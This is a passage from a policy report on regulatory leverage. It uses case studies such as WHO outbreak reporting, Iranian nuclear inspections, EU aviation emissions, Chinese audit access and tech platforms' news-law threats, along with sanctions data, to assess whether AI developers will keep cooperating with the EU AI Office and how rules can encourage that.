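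In terms of the earlier model, the reform raised p₀, the chance of a penalty for withholding. The same logic applies to AI incidents, but the WHO had far better outside sources than the AI Office has. The WHO learned about SARS from news reports and from hospitals in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi where staff had caught the disease.

South Africa shows that a government may keep cooperating even after it suffers for doing so. On 24 November 2021 it reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Within days Britain, EU countries and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples they had collected before South Africa's report. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly, and scientists there warned that cancelled flights could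 leave them short of laboratory supplies.

South African scientists nevertheless continued to publish genetic sequences. They had professional reasons to share their work, and withholding it would have achieved little because Botswana and Hong Kong had also found the variant. One country's conduct over a few weeks doesn't show how other governments that were watching will behave when they find the next variant.

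### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Indonesia withheld virus samples because it wanted a larger share of the benefits from them. By early 2007 more people had died of H5N1 bird flu there than in any other country, and scientists needed its samples to track the virus and develop vaccines. *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (CIDRAP News, 2007) reported that the WHO had received none since the end of 2006.

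Countries gave samples to a WHO network free of charge. Companies then used them to develop and patent vaccines that countries such as Indonesia couldn't afford. An Australian company's vaccine based on an Indonesian strain reportedly prompted Indonesia to make further samples conditional on better access to vaccines (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*, which sets out Indonesia's position, also stresses a country's sovereignty over biological material found on its territory.

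Indonesia's legal position was stronger than its critics suggested. No treaty governed the WHO's influenza network, and the revised health regulations had not yet taken effect. Those regulations required governments to share "public health information", but they did not mention virus samples. The United States insisted that the duty covered samples because monitoring a virus without them is so difficult. But the regulations list what countries must send, such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, and the list includes no biological material. Negotiators had also dropped a draft clause that named samples separately.

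In March 2007 Indonesia reached an interim agreement to resume sending samples, and 18 Asia-Pacific countries called for fairer access to vaccines, according to *Donor Leverage and Access to Bird Flu Vaccines*. But the dispute continued, and Indonesia withheld samples for much of that year. The WHO's members did not adopt a permanent framework until May 2011. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) says the framework gives equal importance to sharing viruses and sharing the benefits. Manufacturers that use the network together pay $28 million a year, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*. They can also promise the WHO part of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic.

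Indonesia therefore obtained much of what it wanted, although it took more than four years. This was leverage, but not reverse conditionality as this report defines it, because Indonesia faced no regulatory threat. Early access to an unreleased AI model, like Indonesia's samples, is valuable, and the law doesn't always require it. But Indonesia wanted a share of the products that others made from its samples, while a developer already owns the product that a regulator wants to examine, so the regulator has much less to offer in return.

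### Nuclear inspections in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Iran's declared nuclear sites under a binding agreement. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, including short-notice visits to suspected sites. Iran began applying it voluntarily in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

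In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law that used nuclear inspectors' access to bargain for sanctions relief. It ordered the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol after 60 days unless certain sanctions on banking and oil ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. It also required Iran's nuclear agency to produce and store at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, as the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* shows. Parliament acted days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, so sanctions were probably not its only reason.

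The Iranian lawmaker Ahmad Amirabadi Farahani said that Iran would "definitely expel" UN nuclear inspectors if the sanctions remained, according to The Business Standard's *Iran will expel UN nuclear inspectors unless sanctions are lifted*. The sanctions remained, but Iran did less than he had threatened. On 21 February 2021, it reached a compromise with the IAEA over the cameras at its nuclear sites, according to The Iran Primer. Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over if the sanctions ended. Two days later, it suspended the Additional Protocol but still allowed the visits its binding agreement required.

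Iran's law failed as leverage, partly because its deadline left the incoming Biden administration only about a month to act. It also hurt the IAEA, which lost information about Iran's programme but had no power to lift American sanctions. The reported pause in the technology deal between Britain and the United States similarly put cooperation between their AI institutes at risk over food standards and a tax, which neither institute controlled.

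Iran's later withdrawals are more like a company's response to its own regulator. In June 2022 the IAEA's governing board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In September 2023, after further criticism from Western governments, it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Inspections continued, but each step reduced what the IAEA could learn from them.

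Iran's withdrawal of cooperation in 2025 followed a military attack. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its duties to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation three days later, and the law took effect on 2 July. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving the attackers a pretext. Because the first attack came only a day after the finding, nobody can say how Iran would have reacted to the finding alone.

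In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but United Nations sanctions returned at the end of that month. In November, after the IAEA's board demanded more information, Iran declared the agreement over. By the end of 2025 inspectors had visited some undamaged sites. They had not been able to check what had happened to the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that the agency believed Iran had held before the attacks.

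Iran was probably protecting itself in 2025, since inspectors' information about surviving equipment could help an enemy choose targets. It may also have hoped to use access to bargain over sanctions. AI developers don't expect a regulator's findings to lead to air strikes, though they do worry that outsiders could leak dangerous information. The distinction between compulsory and voluntary access applies to AI better than Iran's fear of attack does. In 2021 Iran ended only its voluntary cooperation and kept to its binding agreement. A developer could similarly answer every formal request from the AI Office while ending its informal briefings.

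### Foreign airlines in Europe's carbon market

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to, from or within Europe. The rule covered whole journeys, including the parts over other countries and the open sea. Airlines received most allowances free and had to buy the rest.

Carnegie Endowment (2012) summarised a discussion in which speakers disagreed about the cost of the EU scheme. One estimated that it would add only €1.9 per passenger flying from China to Europe, while another put the cost to the airline industry at €700 million in 2012. Foreign governments also objected in principle to paying the EU for emissions outside its airspace.

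On 6 February 2012 China's aviation authority banned Chinese airlines from joining the EU's emissions trading scheme without the authority's approval or raising fares to pay for it, according to Vedder Price's *The European Union's Emissions Trading Scheme*. China also suspended the purchase of at least 45 Airbus aircraft worth about €10 billion, as Mondaq's *Aviation and the EU ETS* reports. In March, on their government's instructions, Indian airlines refused to give the EU their 2011 emissions data.

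Refusing to send emissions data was a withdrawal of cooperation because it left the regulator with less information, whereas freezing aircraft orders was retaliation. The refusal is also the aviation measure closest to what a government could do over AI. A government could order its developers not to answer the AI Office's questions, as India ordered its airlines not to report their emissions.

The United States prepared a similar ban. In October 2011, the House of Representatives passed a bill to prohibit American airlines from taking part in the European scheme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation and the European Union's Emission Trading Scheme*. Vedder Price pointed out that American airlines would then have broken either American or European law whenever they flew to Europe.

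On 11 November 2012 the European Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" for flights to and from Europe. It suspended their obligations under the EU's emissions trading scheme for a year, until after the next assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, according to Morgan Lewis' *International Flights Obtain Legal Reprieves From Applicability of European Emissions Trading System*. Flights within Europe remained covered. The scheme covered 84 million tonnes of emissions that year instead of the 210 million that the EU had planned to cap, according to Sandbag's *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2013). European airlines produced 75 million of the 84 million tonnes, so the EU had largely stopped regulating foreign airlines' emissions.

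The Commission said it was responding to progress in the ICAO talks, which gave it a respectable reason to retreat. But combined pressure from China, India and the United States probably mattered more, since they had already made the original plan very hard to enforce. It is impossible to tell from the evidence which government's threat had the greatest effect.

The House still gave the American bill final approval two days after the retreat, and it became law on 27 November. The Congressional Research Service's *Update on Controlling Greenhouse Gases from International Aviation* reports that Senator John Thune, a sponsor of the bill, welcomed the suspension but noted that it did not rule out future charges on foreign airlines. The final law allowed but did not require the transport secretary to ban American airlines from the EU scheme.

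In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on a global scheme that requires airlines to buy offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, when emissions from international flights exceed a set baseline. The agreement made participation voluntary for countries until 2027. Governments had discussed aviation emissions at ICAO for years without such an agreement, so the EU's threat may have helped to produce one. If so, this resembles pre-emption, because opponents of a strict regional rule accepted a milder global one.

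### American inspections of Chinese audits

A threat in a 2020 American law led to more access for inspectors. Chinese companies that sell shares in New York need an auditor that the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), can inspect. For more than a decade, China refused to let the PCAOB fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Its stated reason was self-protection, because the auditors' papers might contain state secrets.

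The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it lacked full access in mainland China and Hong Kong. More than 200 companies, including Alibaba, risked being delisted from American exchanges, possibly as early as 2024.

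On 26 August 2022, US and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on access. More than 30 PCAOB inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms. On 15 December, the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The access was sufficient for inspectors to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

The model predicts this outcome. China could be fairly sure that its companies would lose their listings if it refused and keep them if it cooperated. It also knew roughly when the penalty would arrive and could prevent it at any time before then. These conditions were unusually clear, and twenty months of pressure under the law got China to cooperate after years of negotiation had failed.

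The Chinese government had other reasons to compromise in 2022, including a weak economy and a steep fall in Chinese technology shares. It may also have reduced what the inspectors could see. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading there and the burden of its rules. If their files were among the most sensitive, their departure would have made it easier for China to open the other companies' files. The same law may therefore have led most companies to cooperate more and a few to leave to avoid its requirements.

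This case is close to the AI Act because the EU can also restrict access to its market. But Alibaba could not have let American inspectors into its auditor's offices on its own, because the Chinese government controlled access. The threat to delist Chinese companies worked because that government wanted them to stay listed. Similarly, if the US government forbade Anthropic to share a model with the Commission, an EU threat to remove the model from the European market would work only if the US government cared enough about Anthropic's sales there.

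### Visa penalties and border control

The EU has punished some countries for refusing to take back citizens whom European governments want to deport. In July 2021 the Commission proposed visa measures against The Gambia, Bangladesh and Iraq. In October the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, adopted only the measures against The Gambia. Gambians had to wait longer for visas and could no longer get one for multiple visits. In December 2022 the Council raised their visa fee from €80 to €120.

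The Gambia's refusal came before these penalties, so it wasn't reverse conditionality. Deportations were unpopular there, and the government had stopped deportation flights to avoid losing support at home, first in 2019 after protests and again in 2021, a presidential election year. In April 2024 the Council removed the higher visa fee because cooperation had improved. The penalties may have contributed to the improvement, but the election was also over, which made it easier for the government to accept flights again.

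Rietig and Walter-Franke concluded in their 2023 study for DGAP that the EU had imposed visa penalties on dependent countries without allies in the EU rather than on the least cooperative ones. Any penalty needs enough votes in the Council, so a member state can defend a country whose help it values for trade or border control. The Gambia is small and had no such defender. The number of countries the EU has penalised is therefore a poor measure of how many have refused to cooperate.

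Morocco had much more bargaining power. In April 2021 Spain admitted Brahim Ghali, the leader of Western Sahara's independence movement, to hospital. Morocco, which claims the territory, protested, and its ambassador in Madrid said that actions have consequences. On 17 and 18 May about 8,000 people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, while Moroccan border guards largely stood aside.

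In March 2022 Spain backed Morocco's plan for Western Sahara to be autonomous under Moroccan rule, and the two countries resumed close cooperation on migration. Morocco's leverage appears to have worked, but Spain had other reasons to repair relations, including trade and security. The crisis shows how much a government can gain by briefly stopping work that a neighbour relies on. But Morocco was reacting to a diplomatic decision, not a visa penalty or another rule, so the crisis is weak evidence of how it would respond to regulation.

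### How far the cases resemble AI

| Case | Threat | What the target withheld | Likely motive | Outcome | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak reports | Trade and travel restrictions | Reports of disease | Self-protection | Reporting rose after vaccine subsidies and the WHO's new powers | Close to incident reporting |
| South Africa, 2021 | Travel bans after reporting Omicron | Nothing known | None | Scientists kept sharing data | Close to early disclosure |
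| Indonesia, 2007 | None | Virus samples | Leverage | Benefit-sharing framework in 2011 | Partial: valuable material with no clear duty to share |
| Iran, 2021 | Sanctions already in force | Voluntary inspections | Leverage | Sanctions stayed and inspectors lost access | Partial: voluntary access beyond a legal minimum |
| Iran, 2025 | Military attack and renewed sanctions | Most inspections | Self-protection, perhaps leverage | Limited inspections by the end of the year | Weak |
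| EU carbon market, 2012 | Duty to hold emission allowances | Emissions data and participation | Leverage | EU exempted flights to and from Europe | Close, if a government tells its developers not to comply |
| Chinese audits, 2020–2022 | Loss of American listings | Audit inspections, before the threat | Self-protection | China granted access | Close to access as a condition of selling |
| The Gambia, 2021 | Visa penalties | Deportation flights, before the penalties | Cost avoidance | Cooperation improved by 2024 | Weak |
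| Morocco, 2021 | None; a dispute over Western Sahara | Border control | Leverage | Spain changed its policy | Weak |

Other governments could see some of what the targets were withholding. Infected travellers crossed borders, Spain could count the people arriving in Ceuta, and the PCAOB knew which auditors it had not inspected. The EU could estimate a missing airline's emissions from its routes and aircraft. The AI Office often has no such way to discover an incident on a developer's internal network, so a power to publish information without the company's consent would help it less than the same power helped the WHO.

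Governments are also freer to refuse than companies, which can't defend a breach of the AI Act by appealing to national sovereignty. These cases are therefore a better guide to whether the United States would share its AI institute's test results than to how fully OpenAI will answer the EU's AI Office.

The penalty also falls on different parties in each case. Chinese companies faced the loss of their listings, and their government cared about those companies. In the Gambian case, the penalty fell on visa applicants, who had less influence over their president than the voters who opposed deportations. A fine under the AI Act would fall directly on the developer, which also decides whether to cooperate unless its home government controls the model.

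The table probably overrepresents states that withheld cooperation as leverage, because they are much easier to spot than states that stayed silent to protect themselves. Laxminarayan and colleagues needed 23 years of reports on two diseases to detect countries that had apparently begun withholding reports of meningitis, and nobody has a comparable record for AI incidents.

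## How far withdrawal can be predicted

A government drafting an AI rule needs three separate forecasts: whether a company will threaten to withdraw cooperation, whether it will do so, and whether the regulator will give way. In January 2021, for example, Google threatened to close its search engine in Australia over a bill that would make it pay for news. It never did, and the government softened the bill anyway. The government could have correctly predicted that Google would react badly without knowing whether Australians would lose access to its search engine.

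No large dataset appears to cover companies' threats against regulators. The closest evidence comes from research on economic sanctions, where one government threatens to cut off trade, aid or travel unless another changes its policy. A company threatening to leave a market is in a similar position to the government threatening sanctions, and the regulator must decide whether to give in.

### What the sanctions data cover

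*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes the TIES dataset, which contains 1,412 cases in which one or more countries threatened or imposed sanctions on another. Countries imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Almost half of the cases are trade disputes, and the United States was the main country making the threat in 48 per cent.

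The success rate of sanctions depends on what counts as success. If success means that the threatened government gave in at least partly, 384 cases succeeded, which is 27 per cent of the total or 37.5 per cent of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as well raises the number to 576, which is 41 per cent of the total or 56 per cent of cases with a known outcome. The same data can therefore support the claim that sanctions usually fail or that they usually work. Anyone forecasting whether a regulator will yield must first decide whether a compromise counts as yielding.

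Of those 576 successes, 262 came before any sanctions began. Threats backed by several countries also did better. On the stricter definition, 51 per cent of joint efforts succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of single-country efforts.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that sanctions looked weaker than they are because earlier researchers had mostly studied those that governments imposed. A government that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has good reason to do so before they start, so the sanctions that do start are aimed mostly at governments determined to resist. In the dataset most researchers used at the time, only five of 116 cases had ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed.

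Studying only the companies that leave can greatly understate how often regulators yield. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies make 100 threats to leave a market and regulators give way to 40 at once. Companies carry out 20 of the other 60 threats, and the remaining 40 are bluffs. Regulators then give way to 4 of the 20 companies that left. A researcher who studies only departures would conclude that regulators yield 20 per cent of the time, when they yielded to 44 per cent of the threats.

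Counting threats as well as departures helps, but researchers can count only the threats they can see. Suppose companies made 20 of the 40 successful threats in private meetings. The public record would then contain 80 threats and 24 concessions, so regulators would appear to yield 30 per cent of the time. Companies would appear to carry out a quarter of their threats, when they really carry out a fifth. The record can also overstate how often threats succeed because, as Drezner notes, a government may never make a threat it expects to fail.

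Drezner tested the argument on 195 cases in which the United States demanded changes to other countries' trade, labour or environmental practices. American law sets out a formal procedure for such threats, including the Section 301 investigations described earlier, so fewer go unrecorded. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) later analysed 625 threats from TIES.

| | Drezner: American demands on trade, labour and the environment | Morgan and Kobayashi: threats by all countries |
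|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Other government gave way before sanctions began | 90 (46%) | 134 (21%) |
| It held out and no sanctions followed | 45 (23%) | 206 (33%) |
| It held out and sanctions began | 60 (31%) | 285 (46%) |
| It gave way after sanctions began | 25 of 60 (42%) | 93 of 285 (33%) |

Drezner gives a higher success rate for threats (66.7 per cent) than for imposed sanctions (41.7 per cent), while Morgan and Kobayashi give a lower one (21.4 against 32.6 per cent). Much of the disagreement arises because Drezner's figure for threats leaves out the cases that went on to sanctions, while Morgan and Kobayashi's includes them. If those cases are excluded, threats in Morgan and Kobayashi's larger dataset succeeded 134 times out of 340, or 39 per cent. That is still higher than their rate for imposed sanctions, but the gap is much smaller than in Drezner's American cases.

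Governments carried out 58 per cent of the threats that had failed, which is the useful figure for the second forecast. Companies probably follow through less often when they threaten to leave a whole market, because they would lose all their revenue there.

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments behave as bargaining models predict, and found little support. Like the simple model earlier in this reference, those models assume that each side weighs the other's costs. They predict that threats work better when the issue matters greatly to the government making them, but threats over security issues worked less often. They also predict that governments are less likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly, because a target that holds out against such a threat must be very determined, but governments were somewhat more likely to impose them. As the models predict,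 threats worked less often when carrying them out would be expensive for the government making them, but this result lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for other factors. Clear demands were more strongly associated with success.

### Public threats by technology companies

The best-known exit threats by technology companies involve four companies and four jurisdictions. Google's dispute with Canada is also included because it lets us compare how the same two companies acted under two similar laws.

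| Case | What the company threatened | Cost to the company | What the regulator did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | To stop operating there if it couldn't comply with the AI Act | Very high: a market of about 450 million people | Publicly refused to bargain | OpenAI said within two days that it had no plans to leave |
| Google, Australia, 2021 | To close its search engine there | Very high: billions of dollars in revenue | Softened its bill | Google stayed and paid publishers |
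| Meta, Australia, 2021 | To block news on Facebook | Low | Softened its bill during the block | Meta restored news after eight days and paid publishers until it let the deals lapse |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | To remove Canadian news from search | Moderate | Agreed to a fixed annual payment | Google kept the news and paid |
| Meta, Canada, 2023 | To block news on Facebook and Instagram | Low | Kept the law | Meta has blocked news since August 2023 |
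| Apple, UK, 2025 | To withdraw secure services before it would weaken them | Low: one optional feature | Reportedly dropped its order, then issued a narrower one | Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption |

OpenAI's threat was the weakest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London on 24 May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He objected that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk". Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Altman withdrew the threat on 26 May (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

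The Decoder (2023) wrote that Altman was stating the obvious in a way that people could take as a threat. As a threat, the statement was hard to believe, because OpenAI's departure would have left the European market to Google. OpenAI also seems to have lost little by backing down. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* (2020) gives three explanations for why governments' threats work: the cost of the sanctions, uncertainty about whether the government will act, and the political damage it would suffer at home for an empty threat. The last probably applies less to companies, which don't answer to voters.

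This case also shows how easily a researcher could credit a threat with a concession it didn't cause. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act that did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. OpenAI had been asking for this since 2022, in meetings and in a seven-page paper, according to documents obtained by TIME. Parliament's committees had also approved separate, lighter duties for such models on 11 May, almost two weeks before Altman spoke. OpenAI's lobbying may well have helped, but Altman's remark in London came too late to explain the change.

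Apple said in 2023 that it would remove services such as FaceTime from the UK rather than weaken their security. In January 2025 the British government reportedly issued a secret order telling the company to make encrypted backups available to investigators, including backups belonging to people outside Britain. The next month Apple stopped offering British customers Advanced Data Protection, which encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them.

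The withdrawal gave the British government part of what it wanted. Apple can read ordinary backups and hand them over under a warrant, so British users who lost the feature became easier to investigate. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new order limited to British users. A forecast that said only that Britain would yield would have looked right in August and wrong in October.

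### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada are closely comparable cases. Both governments wanted Google and Meta to pay publishers for news, and used the prospect of compulsory arbitration to get them to negotiate. In both countries, the companies threatened to remove news or a whole service, and American trade officials objected but did not retaliate.

In Australia, the prime minister's public refusal to give in would have been a poor guide to what his government did a month later. After Google's threat in January 2021, Scott Morrison said that his government did not respond to threats. On 18 February, Meta blocked news for Australian users, along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Former employees later alleged that Meta had blocked those pages deliberately to gain leverage, while Meta said it was a mistake. Five days into the block, the government agreed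 to changes that would require it to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before subjecting the platform to arbitration.

According to InnovationAus, the late changes allowed Google and Meta to avoid designation, the step that would have brought them under the law's arbitration rules. Both companies still paid, Google through 23 agreements and Meta through 13, according to Mumbrella's *News Bargaining Code is for ‘fair remuneration’, not for redistribution of resources*. The competition regulator estimated the agreements' total value at more than A$200 million. The Australian Treasury (2022) concluded that such deals were highly unlikely to have happened without the law, although confidentiality clauses prevented its reviewers from seeing the contracts.

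The government had designated no company by late 2022, according to Information Age. This is the pattern Drezner described, with the regulator making the threat. A researcher who counted only designated platforms might conclude that the law had done nothing.

Canada passed its Online News Act in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there on 1 August. The government stopped advertising on Meta's platforms but did not repeal the law. Meta kept blocking news during that summer's wildfires, despite complaints that people fleeing them couldn't share news reports. The government did compromise with Google, which agreed in November to pay C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million the government had estimated the company might owe under draft regulations.

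An Australian minister could decide not to designate a platform, but the Canadian law applied to any platform that met its criteria, so Meta could be certain of escaping it only by carrying no news. The Australian bill was also easy to change because parliament was still debating it when Meta acted, while the Canadian parliament had already passed its law.

Australia's law was the first of its kind in 2021, but by 2023 California was considering a similar bill, and a payment in Canada would have encouraged other governments to pass such laws. Meta was also losing interest in news, which it said made up less than 3 per cent of what Canadians saw in their Facebook feeds. In 2024 it declined to renew its Australian deals. This suggests that Meta's changing business explains at least as much of the Canadian outcome as anything the Canadian government did.

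A year after Meta's block began, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a project of McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms made up for little of this, and the outlets' total engagement on social media fell by 43 per cent. About 30 per cent of local outlets that had used social media had stopped posting on it. Only 22 per cent of Canadians knew the block existed. Early figures from two analytics companies showed almost no change in how much Canadians used Facebook. Publishers suffered most of the harm, which helps explain why Meta could keep the block in place for years.

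Australia began redesigning its system after Meta said it would stop paying for news, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia to make tech companies pay more news outlets for content* (2026). Hamit's *Australia passes law pushing digital platforms to pay news publishers* (2026) reports that parliament passed a law in August 2026 under which large platforms must either make deals with at least eight news businesses or pay a charge. The charge is 2.5 per cent of a platform's Australian digital advertising revenue, and it applies even if the platform carries no news, according to ChannelNews' *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*. The companies persuaded the government to base the charge only on digital advertising, the broadcaster ABC reported in an article relayed by FNSI's *Australia, arriva il News Bargaining Incentive* (2026).

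Blocking news in Australia again would not reduce this charge for Meta. If Meta weighs only the costs and benefits within Australia, it should be less likely to block news there than it was in 2021. It might still do so to discourage other governments from copying the law.

### Candidate predictors

These cases and the earlier model suggest five predictors. A company should be more likely to withdraw when it would lose little by doing so. It has more reason to threaten withdrawal, and to follow through, when other jurisdictions may copy the rule. It should be less likely to withdraw when the law requires it to cooperate, because it would be penalized for refusing. The regulator should be more likely to yield when it depends heavily on what the company might withdraw, and when the company's home government is willing to retaliate.

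Two of the five can't be tested on these cases because they don't vary. In every case, other governments might have copied the rule, and no law obliged the company to keep offering the product at stake. The table uses the other three to predict withdrawal when the cost to the company is low, and a concession when the regulator's dependence is high or the home government's backing is strong.

| Case | Cost of withdrawing | Regulator's dependence | Home government's backing | Forecast | Outcome |
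|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU | High | Medium | Weak | Stays; no concession | Correct |
| Google, Australia | High | High | Weak | Stays; concession | Correct |
| Meta, Australia | Low | Medium | Weak | Withdraws; no concession | Wrong about the concession |
| Google, Canada | Medium | High | Weak | Stays; concession | Correct |
| Meta, Canada | Low | Medium | Weak | Withdraws; no concession | Correct |
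| Apple, UK | Low | Low | Strong | Withdraws; concession | Withdrew; concession only partial |

In all six cases, how much the company stood to lose by withdrawing correctly predicts whether it withdrew. Coin tosses would get all six right only once in 64 tries. But whoever rated the losses already knew what the companies had done. Google's potential loss in Canada, for example, is rated "medium" because its search engine would have been less useful without news. If Google had removed the news, the rater might have called the same loss "low".

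Forecasts of whether the regulator will yield are less accurate. Meta has identical ratings in Australia and Canada, but only Australia made it a concession. A rule that predicted concessions at medium dependence would be right for Meta in Australia but wrong for Meta in Canada and for OpenAI. The legal differences described above might explain why the two countries responded differently, but adding them as a sixth predictor to explain one of six cases would not prove that they matter.

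The first forecast, whether a company will make a threat at all, can't be tested here because every company in the table made one. A proper test needs companies that faced a similar rule and did not threaten to leave. Microsoft, for example, publicly supported Australia's news law and offered its search engine Bing as a replacement for Google. To study which governments threaten sanctions, Morgan and Kobayashi compared nearly 850,000 combinations of a country, a possible opponent and a year, almost all of them without a threat. Countries threatened more often if they were rich, had close trade ties to the other country or were in an active military dispute with it. Nobody has a similar list for companies and regulators.

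The predictors also don't explain differences between AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the European Commission in May 2026, although they faced the same law, could both withhold access without penalty and had the same home government. None of the predictors differs between the two companies, so the explanation is probably their models or priorities.

All six cases involve products, so they can't show how often companies cancel briefings or send incident reports with little detail, which may worry AI regulators more. Late releases are visible, and GovAI has counted them. They are far more common than complete exits.

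### Writing and scoring a forecast

Writing forecasts down before the outcome is known prevents people from adjusting the predictors afterwards. Each forecast needs a date, a named company or group, and an outcome that two strangers reading the news would judge the same way. "Developers will resist the bill" has no date, doesn't identify which developers, and leaves unclear what counts as resistance.

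Suppose a government proposes a law that would give its AI institute access to unreleased models. A forecaster could ask three questions about one developer, each with a deadline of 31 December 2027:

1. Will the developer say publicly that it may keep a model out of the country because of the bill?
2. Will it release a model in the United States and keep it out of the country for at least 90 days, giving the law as a reason?
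3. Will the government remove or narrow the duty to give access?

The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one.

Suppose the forecaster gives probabilities of 70, 20 and 40 per cent. The developer makes the threat but releases its models on time, and the government narrows the duty.

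| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.7 | 1 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Withdrawal | 0.2 | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Concession | 0.4 | 1 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.16 |

Answering 50 per cent to every question would give an average score of 0.25. This forecaster did better, mainly on the first two questions. Because the questions were scored separately, we can also see that the forecaster was weakest at judging the government, which a single forecast about "resistance" would have hidden.

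For rare events, a Brier score of 0.25 is too easy a standard. If 2 companies in 100 leave a market, someone who says 2 per cent for every company scores 0.0196 without knowing anything about them. A forecaster has to score lower than that to show real knowledge. A forecaster who gave 20 per cent to ten companies, including the two that left, and zero to the other 90 would score 0.016. That is only slightly better, even though the forecaster had narrowed 100 companies down to ten, so it would take many such forecasts to tell skill from luck.

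## Designing rules that keep cooperation going

A regulator can write a rule that gives every developer less reason to withhold cooperation, even if it can't predict which ones will. The provisions it needs depend on the developer's motive. Confidentiality reassures a company that fears how its reports will be used, but it won't keep a company that considers the market too small to be worth the effort. A company bargaining for a weaker law may accept the confidentiality and keep bargaining.

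### Penalising silence instead of disclosure

A safe harbour addresses the self-protection motive by promising no penalty, or a smaller one, to a party that reports or complies in a stated way. An AI law could forbid the authority to fine a developer based on an incident report the developer filed itself, if the report is honest and on time and the developer fixes the problem. A developer that hid an incident would face separate fines for hiding it and for whatever caused it.

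Companies will find it easier to believe that their incident reports won't be used against them if the people who receive the reports can't impose fines. The EU could send the reports to ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, for example, which would pass on anonymised lessons and any case in which people were still in danger. Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents once the law protected them. A 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure takes a similar approach. Agencies generally can't take enforcement action using information they obtained solely through a company's report, and plaintiffs can't use the reports in lawsuits. Keeping reports out of lawsuits would matter to AI developers too, since many face copyright claims.

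A separate body makes supervision harder, because the AI Office might learn that a monitoring system had failed without learning whose it was. Safe harbours can also encourage negligence, since a company that can escape a fine by reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it. Excluding incidents that cause serious harm from the safe harbour, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did, discourages companies from disclosing the worst cases. An AI law could instead exclude companies that behaved badly, for example by ignoring a written warning from their own staff. But those companies would then have the strongest reason to stay silent, so a safe harbour works well only if the regulator has some chance of discovering what companies hide.

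### Making a minimum compulsory

If the law requires a minimum level of cooperation, such as briefings, developers have less reason to withdraw it as leverage, because doing so would be a violation. An AI law could require developers to keep logs for two years, give official testers each powerful model a month before release, and provide an engineer to answer the testers' questions. In 2021, Iran ended voluntary nuclear inspections but kept to the compulsory ones.

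The danger is that companies will do only the minimum. Suppose two of six developers each tell the regulator about ten problems under a voluntary system, and the other four reveal nothing. Under a compulsory system, all six answer cautiously and reveal four problems each. The total rises from 20 to 24, and the regulator learns something about the four companies that had told it nothing, but it learns less about the two that used to be frank.

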